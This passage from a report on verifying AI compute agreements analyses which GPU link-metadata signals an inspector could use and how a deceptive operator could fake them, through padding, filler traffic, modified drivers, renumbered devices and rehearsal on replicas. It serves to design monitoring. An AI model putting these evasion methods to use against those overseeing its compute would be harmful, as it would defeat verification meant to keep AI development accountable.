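Serving is recognizable by frequent, small copies from the GPU to the CPU. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens to the CPU, which passes them on to the users. In the example, an observer would see 156 copies a second, each with 64 tokens, or 256 bytes. If the software does not pad these copies and the packet lengths are readable, the inspector could also estimate the number of users. A training run instead receives a few hundred kilobytes of new text per GPU every seven seconds and sends back little except occasional progress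 figures and the checkpoints.

Reinforcement learning would produce signs of both training and serving. The model generates text, which is scored and then used to update the weights. While the model generates text, the traffic would look like serving because the GPUs are doing the same work. An inspector would have to watch long enough to see the weight updates.

### How software settings change the signal

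Even if an inspector could identify each kernel launch on PCIe, the number of launches would be a poor measure of a GPU's work, because an operator can change it greatly by turning CUDA graphs on or off. A CUDA graph is a recording of many launches that the CPU can later start with a single command. Operators commonly use graphs because they make models faster, especially in CC mode, where every launch is slow.

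The effect is clear in Asad and Grunseid's imitation language model, whose 181 launches per step came from five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers and one more to choose the next token. The rates in the last two rows follow from their step times with and without a graph:

| B200 in CC mode | Separate launches | One CUDA graph |
|---|---|---|
| Launches per step | 181 | 1 |
| Time per step | 6.36 ms | 2.59 ms |
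| Steps per second | 157 | 386 |
| Launches per second | About 28,500 | 386 |

With the graph, the GPU did almost 2.5 times as much work per second with 1/74 of the launches. An inspector who measured work by launches would have concluded that the GPU was nearly idle.

Commercial serving software usually falls between these extremes. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, vLLM divided its graph at every attention layer and needed about 185 launches per step. A software update that captured the whole step in one graph could cut the count by more than 99%, even if the model and users stayed the same. The tiny copies of tokens would be a steadier guide, because the CPU needs the tokens however the software launches the work.

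Server settings also affect NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs and then across four. Four GPUs delivered 94% as many tokens per second as eight. In a ring all-reduce of *S* bytes, *n* GPUs send a total of 2(*n* − 1) × *S* bytes, which is 14 × *S* for eight GPUs and 6 × *S* for four. If the server used rings, total all-reduce traffic would have fallen by about 60% while output fell by only 6%. An inspector's alarm for sudden drops in traffic would then have flagged a routine change made to save money.

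## Judging which signals hold up against an operator who wants to mislead

An operator hiding a training run could make the same changes to its traffic that an honest operator may make to save money. It could also send filler traffic solely to mislead, and encryption would make the filler look like any other data.

Cankaya assumes that such an operator is a "covert adversary", one who wants to cheat without being caught. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Even weak signals can therefore deter cheating. If an inspector had a 5% chance each month of noticing a hidden training run, the chance of noticing it within two years would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

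That calculation assumes that every month brings a new chance to catch the operator. But as Cankaya points out, an operator can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitored system. For link metadata, the replica only has to be another NVIDIA server with a meter attached, and a disguise that went undetected in rehearsal would probably go undetected every month. The inspector therefore needs signals that are hard to fake even with practice.

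### What the operator can change

An operator can easily change the size of a single transfer by padding it, splitting it or combining it with others. Padding uses bandwidth, but many servers have plenty to spare. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters, hourly checkpoints came to about 2.3 terabytes a day on PCIe. Filler averaging 27 megabytes per second would match that total and use only 0.3% of the 10 gigabytes per second that a B200 can move in CC mode.

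Hiding real checkpoints is harder. Splitting a 96-gigabyte checkpoint into small pieces doesn't reduce the total, which is far more than the example server sends its users in a day. The operator could save checkpoints less often, but would then lose more work whenever a chip failed.

The operator can also delay a transfer, but it cannot send data before the data exists. Delays can waste GPU time during training. A gradient exchange inside a server normally takes a fraction of a second. If a training step normally took seven seconds and the operator stretched the exchange over another seven while the GPUs waited, the step would take about twice as long. An inspector might notice the unusual timing, but congestion or a faulty part can also delay traffic.

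Patterns in the bounce buffer, such as the 517-kilobyte pieces and the readable queue headers, depend on software that the operator may control. The operator could modify NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, which writes the headers, to add meaningless control calls. CUDA is closed-source, so changing the size of the pieces would be harder, but any program can make extra copies. The CPU's attestation might expose a modified driver, although the TEE.fail attack can forge that evidence.

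Endpoint identifiers are not reliable by themselves. The host assigns PCIe bus numbers and IDE stream numbers, so an operator could rearrange them at a restart with little effort. A physical port with a sealed cable is a better identifier, because moving the cable should break the seal.

### What a vendor update could remove

A signal can also disappear when NVIDIA changes its software. If NVIDIA encrypted the metadata of the control queues, as Gu and colleagues recommended, inspectors could no longer read the queues' sequence numbers once the operator installed the new driver, even if an agreement relied on them.

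The change probably would not need new hardware. The control processor's firmware usually comes in the same package as the driver, so one update can replace the software at both ends of the queue. NVIDIA has changed such protections before. An earlier driver signed the memory-scrubbing commands with a key it also used for other work, and later versions added two keys used only for scrubbing.

Gu and colleagues also suggested hiding the size of small transfers, either by making every control call take the same time or by adding random delays. They did not measure how much either would reduce speed. Random delays would blur a single measurement, but an inspector could average out the delays over thousands of measurements. Constant timing would remove the timing difference that reveals the size.

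An agreement could forbid such updates, but the operator would then have to keep running software with published weaknesses and might miss unrelated security fixes. Requiring NVIDIA to announce changes in advance would be more practical, because it would give the inspector time to find a substitute signal. Either way, implementation leaks are too short-lived to support a legal limit, though an inspector can use them as extra evidence while they last.

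Routing metadata should last longer, because the hardware needs it to deliver data and a driver update cannot change that. New hardware could hide some of it, as partial header encryption does with addresses, but an inspector could still measure traffic volume unless the hardware filled the link with dummy data.

### Why a low total says more than a high one

Suppose an inspector's meters count *C* bytes leaving a group of chips in a day, of which *D* bytes are useful data. If the meters are accurate and cover every link, *D* must lie between zero and *C*. A low count therefore shows that the chips sent little useful data, but a high count doesn't show that they sent a lot, because any share of it could be filler.

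The inspector could use a traffic meter to check a promise such as "these servers will exchange no more than 2 gigabytes an hour", but not a promise to keep the servers busy with customers' requests. An operator could appear to keep the second promise by sending filler traffic while the GPUs trained a model.

Enforcing a cap depends on an accurate meter. An operator that exceeds the cap wants the meter to read too low, so a cap needs an independent meter more than most other uses of metadata do.

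The meters also have to cover every link, because an undeclared 100-gigabit network cable could carry 16 gigabytes in 1.3 seconds. Slower hidden channels, such as those that use radio, sound or power lines, matter less. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that shielding, jamming, sensors and inspections could hold them to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, sending a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

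A low count also gives no information about chips that the operator has not declared, because a device on a cable cannot detect a second data center. Cankaya and colleagues leave those chips outside the scope of their gateway for the same reason.

### Capping how much chips may communicate

Enforcing a low cap on traffic between servers would still let them answer users but would make it hard for them to train a large model together. The example model has 16 gigabytes of gradients, so if two servers trained it with a ring all-reduce, each would send 16 gigabytes per step. At a cap of 1 megabyte per second, sending that data would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, while the whole step would otherwise take seven seconds.

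*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. The paper proposed a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second and an alert when total traffic in an hour passed 2 gigabytes. Steady traffic at the limit would trigger the alert, since it adds up to 3.6 gigabytes an hour.

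Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor sampled the traffic rate every 15 seconds, so it could miss a short burst between samples. The hourly total includes such bursts because the counter keeps rising between readings. But the monitor was ordinary software on the operator's servers, and they call it "trivially spoofable". The A100 also has no CC mode, but a cap should still work on confidential GPUs because it needs only a byte count, and encryption adds very little to that count for large messages.

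#### Training that communicates less

The main objection is that training may not always need so much communication. In DiLoCo, each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the servers combine their changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which a version of DiLoCo needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth for comparable results, and warns that caps could quickly lose their effect. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also reports reductions in bandwidth of several orders of magnitude in simulations.

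Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges, against their own limit. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alert. Spreading the traffic out would not have helped much, because sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes about 28 hours, while the original run would have sent its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half.

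Whether a cap holds depends heavily on model size. The table compares the example model with DeepSeek-R1, using Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough figure of 10 seconds per step for the larger one. It assumes servers exchange their changes once every 500 steps.

| | 8 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for 500 steps | 58 minutes | 83 minutes |
| One exchange at 16 bits per value | 16 GB | 1.34 TB |
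| Time to send it at 1 MB/s | 4.4 hours | 15.5 days |
| One exchange at 4 bits per value | 4 GB | 0.34 TB |
| Time to send it at 1 MB/s | 1.1 hours | 3.9 days |

With 4-bit exchanges, the cap would barely slow the small model, though training it would still trigger the hourly alert. The large model would take nearly 70 times as long to train. These figures assume that a model learns as well from rare, heavily compressed exchanges, which may not be true. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) found that models learned only modestly worse with infrequent exchanges and compressed traffic between the parts of a model, but its largest model had 1 billion parameters.

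#### Other conditions

A cap between servers does not affect training inside one server. The example model fits in a single eight-GPU machine, so an operator could train it without sending anything across the boundary. If the boundary surrounded a 72-GPU rack, nine times as many GPUs could train together without being limited by the cap.

Some kinds of training also exchange less data by design. Fine-tuning 1% of the example model's parameters would reduce each exchange to 0.16 gigabytes, which would take under three minutes to send under the cap. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing can go into generating text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a cap might not slow such training much, because it doesn't slow the text generation.

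Lowering the cap would catch more training but also interfere with honest work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU rack serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for its text, which is already above their cap. In their tests, a server that received one image request every two seconds peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, so a busier one might exceed the cap too. Video needed less because each clip took longer to generate.

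Loading a model is another exception, because at 1 megabyte per second the example model's 16 gigabytes of weights would take 4.4 hours to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or keeping approved models on a server that the inspector trusts. A meter that counts each direction separately would help distinguish loading, which sends data one way, from ordinary gradient exchange, which sends similar amounts both ways.

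### Looking inside a sample of the traffic

Other proposals assume that totals are not enough. Cankaya expects coarse measurements, such as the share of computing that goes to training, to reveal little about whether an operator is running an unapproved model or using an approved one for a forbidden purpose. An agreement that prohibits either needs evidence about individual workloads. A cap has a narrower purpose, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that it does not distinguish between models.

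Baker and colleagues propose using taps to record random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, including kernels. Computers secured by both sides would then re-run some of the kernels and compare the samples with the code the operator had declared. The researchers consider the last step, showing that the chips ran only the declared code, unsolved.

Encryption stands in the way even of the first step. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways around it:

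- **Disclose some keys.** The operator would release keys only to chips that it oversees, if the hardware allows this.
- **Switch confidential computing off.** The operator would run most chips without it and keep it for occasional tests on a small fraction of them.

On an H100, it looks possible for an operator to disclose the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU. CUDA fetches its session keys inside the confidential VM, so an operator that owns the VM could extract them. Because each direction has its own key, the operator could reveal what entered the GPU without revealing what came out.

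A key released to decrypt a sample would also decrypt other traffic. All the channels of one kind that use the same copy engine share its keys, and the key would work on any of their traffic that someone had recorded since the session began. The operator would therefore want to control the recordings as well as the keys. The inspector could check that a key was genuine, because a false one would normally fail the authentication check on the recorded messages.

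NVLink traffic is harder to make readable, because NVIDIA has not said whether anyone can extract the keys that Blackwell's hardware uses. An operator might have to turn off CC mode, which it could not do for customers who had paid for confidential computing.

Metadata can show whether a sample is complete. Suppose an operator's declared workloads account for 40 terabytes in a week, but the packet lengths add up to 55. The inspector would not know what the other 15 terabytes were, but would know which hours to ask about. The inspector can also read metadata without the operator's encryption keys, so an agreement could routinely rely on totals and require the operator to reveal content only when the totals did not match its declaration.

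As with duplicate meters, both sides would need to agree in advance on how to handle a mismatch. The same 15 terabytes could come from a hidden training run or from a backup that someone forgot to declare, and Cankaya warns that an inspector who treats every fault as cheating could destroy the agreement.

### Letting the chip report on itself

A chip has better access to its own computations than any outside instrument. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending today's attestation from single devices to a whole data center. Outsiders could check signed evidence from the chips alongside footage from tamper-evident cameras and building entry records. An operator could then prove a fact about a model, such as its general architecture, without revealing the weights.

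Petrie and Aarne describe hardware for this purpose, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A small auditable processor checks an AI chip's work, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest design, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component called an interlock.

The interlocks could also control which chips work together:

1. The operator declares which devices will communicate and gives a unique identifier for each.
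2. Each device asks an outside authority for permission, which can include a limit on bandwidth or time.
3. The authority returns an approval and the public keys of the permitted partners.
4. Each device encrypts its session key so that only those partners can read it.

A chip outside the group would receive only ciphertext it could not decrypt. Endpoint identity would then be much stronger evidence than a bus number, and the hardware could enforce a cap directly.

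Current NVIDIA GPUs do not have these features. Petrie and Aarne think software based on confidential computing could arrive sooner, but would probably not withstand a sophisticated operator with unlimited physical access. They expect a state could also break the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that most of the mechanisms well suited to treaties still need research, and that those available now are of limited use for them.

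An inspector could check the chip's own report against metadata from an outside meter. If a GPU signed a statement that it had sent 40 terabytes and a sealed meter on its only outgoing link counted 60, at least one of the two figures would be wrong. Compromised firmware can sign a false number, but it cannot remove bytes that have already crossed the cable. The check would work best on PCIe and network links. An outside meter is hard to install on NVLink, so the inspector might have only the chip's signed count there.

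### What metadata reveals about the operator

Operators can reasonably object to detailed metadata. In the training example, each GPU sent 28 gigabytes per step. Anyone who assumed a ring of eight GPUs could divide by 1.75 to get 16 gigabytes of gradients, then by two bytes per value to get 8 billion parameters. The gaps between bursts would show how long each step took. On a machine that serves users, the number and size of the small copies to the CPU could show how many customers were active at each moment, which a competitor would like to know.

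Sarbakysh and Moskvin think an operator could easily reduce this risk, and point out that it could encrypt all the traffic that passes through the limiter. That protects the content but does nothing to hide the totals. The operator's better answer is to report less detail. Each step in that direction also removes something that the inspector might need:

| What the inspector receives | What it reveals in the example | What the inspector loses |
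|---|---|---|
| A total every second | Approximate model size, step time and customer load | Patterns that repeat many times a second |
| A total every minute | Average training traffic and customer load | The seven-second training cycle |
| A total every hour | The daily rise and fall in customer load | The timing of individual checkpoints |
| A total every day | Average load | Warning of a breach until the day is over |
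| An alert when traffic exceeds the cap | Almost nothing below the cap | Any chance to look for other patterns |

Even coarse totals can reveal something about what a program is doing, as the NVBleed experiments showed with readings taken once a second.

Another way to protect secrets is to delay disclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators could receive detailed logs after a fixed period, when the logs would be less useful to a competitor. But with a three-month delay, an operator could finish a two-month training run before the inspector saw any sign of it. Sending hourly totals promptly and the details later would reduce that risk.

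The logs could also stay on site unless a dispute arose. They would take up little space, since recording one eight-byte total every second comes to about 250 megabytes per link in a year. Keeping the detail would also discourage cheating, because the inspector could later search old records with better software, and an operator would have to disguise its traffic against methods that did not exist yet.

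A program on site could analyze the detailed record and send out only a verdict. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a program would sometimes flag an honest operator, who might not want to reveal the real workload to disprove the finding. They suggest that the operator could instead reproduce the false alarm with a harmless workload. A dishonest operator with a copy of the program could keep adjusting its traffic until the program no longer flagged it, so the inspector would still want the totals.

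### The signals in order of strength

The ranking below starts with the signals that are hardest for an operator to falsify without leaving a trace, assuming the inspector has an independent meter.

| Signal | Type | What the operator can do, and the cost | Would it show? | Could an update remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total volume, as a ceiling | Routing metadata | Communicate less, which can slow or limit training; use a hidden link | A hidden link might, in an inspection | Only if new hardware filled the link with dummy data |
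| Endpoint identity from a sealed port | Physical record | Move the cable, at little cost | Yes, if the seal works | No |
| Timing over seconds or longer | Routing metadata | Delay transfers, which can waste GPU time | Perhaps, but faults look similar | Unlikely |
| Size of a single transfer | Routing metadata | Pad, split or combine transfers, usually at little cost | Rarely | Unlikely on PCIe; unknown on NVLink |
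| Endpoint identity from packet headers | Routing metadata | Renumber devices, at almost no cost | Only against a physical record | Yes, with a new standard and new chips |
| High total volume, as proof of useful work | Routing metadata | Send filler, at little cost on an idle link | No | Only if new hardware filled the link with dummy data |
| Differences of microseconds | Mostly implementation leak | Add small delays, at little cost | Rarely | Yes |
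| Bounce-buffer pieces and queue headers | Implementation leak | Make extra copies or modify the driver, for some engineering work | Perhaps, through attestation | Yes; TDISP could remove the buffers entirely |
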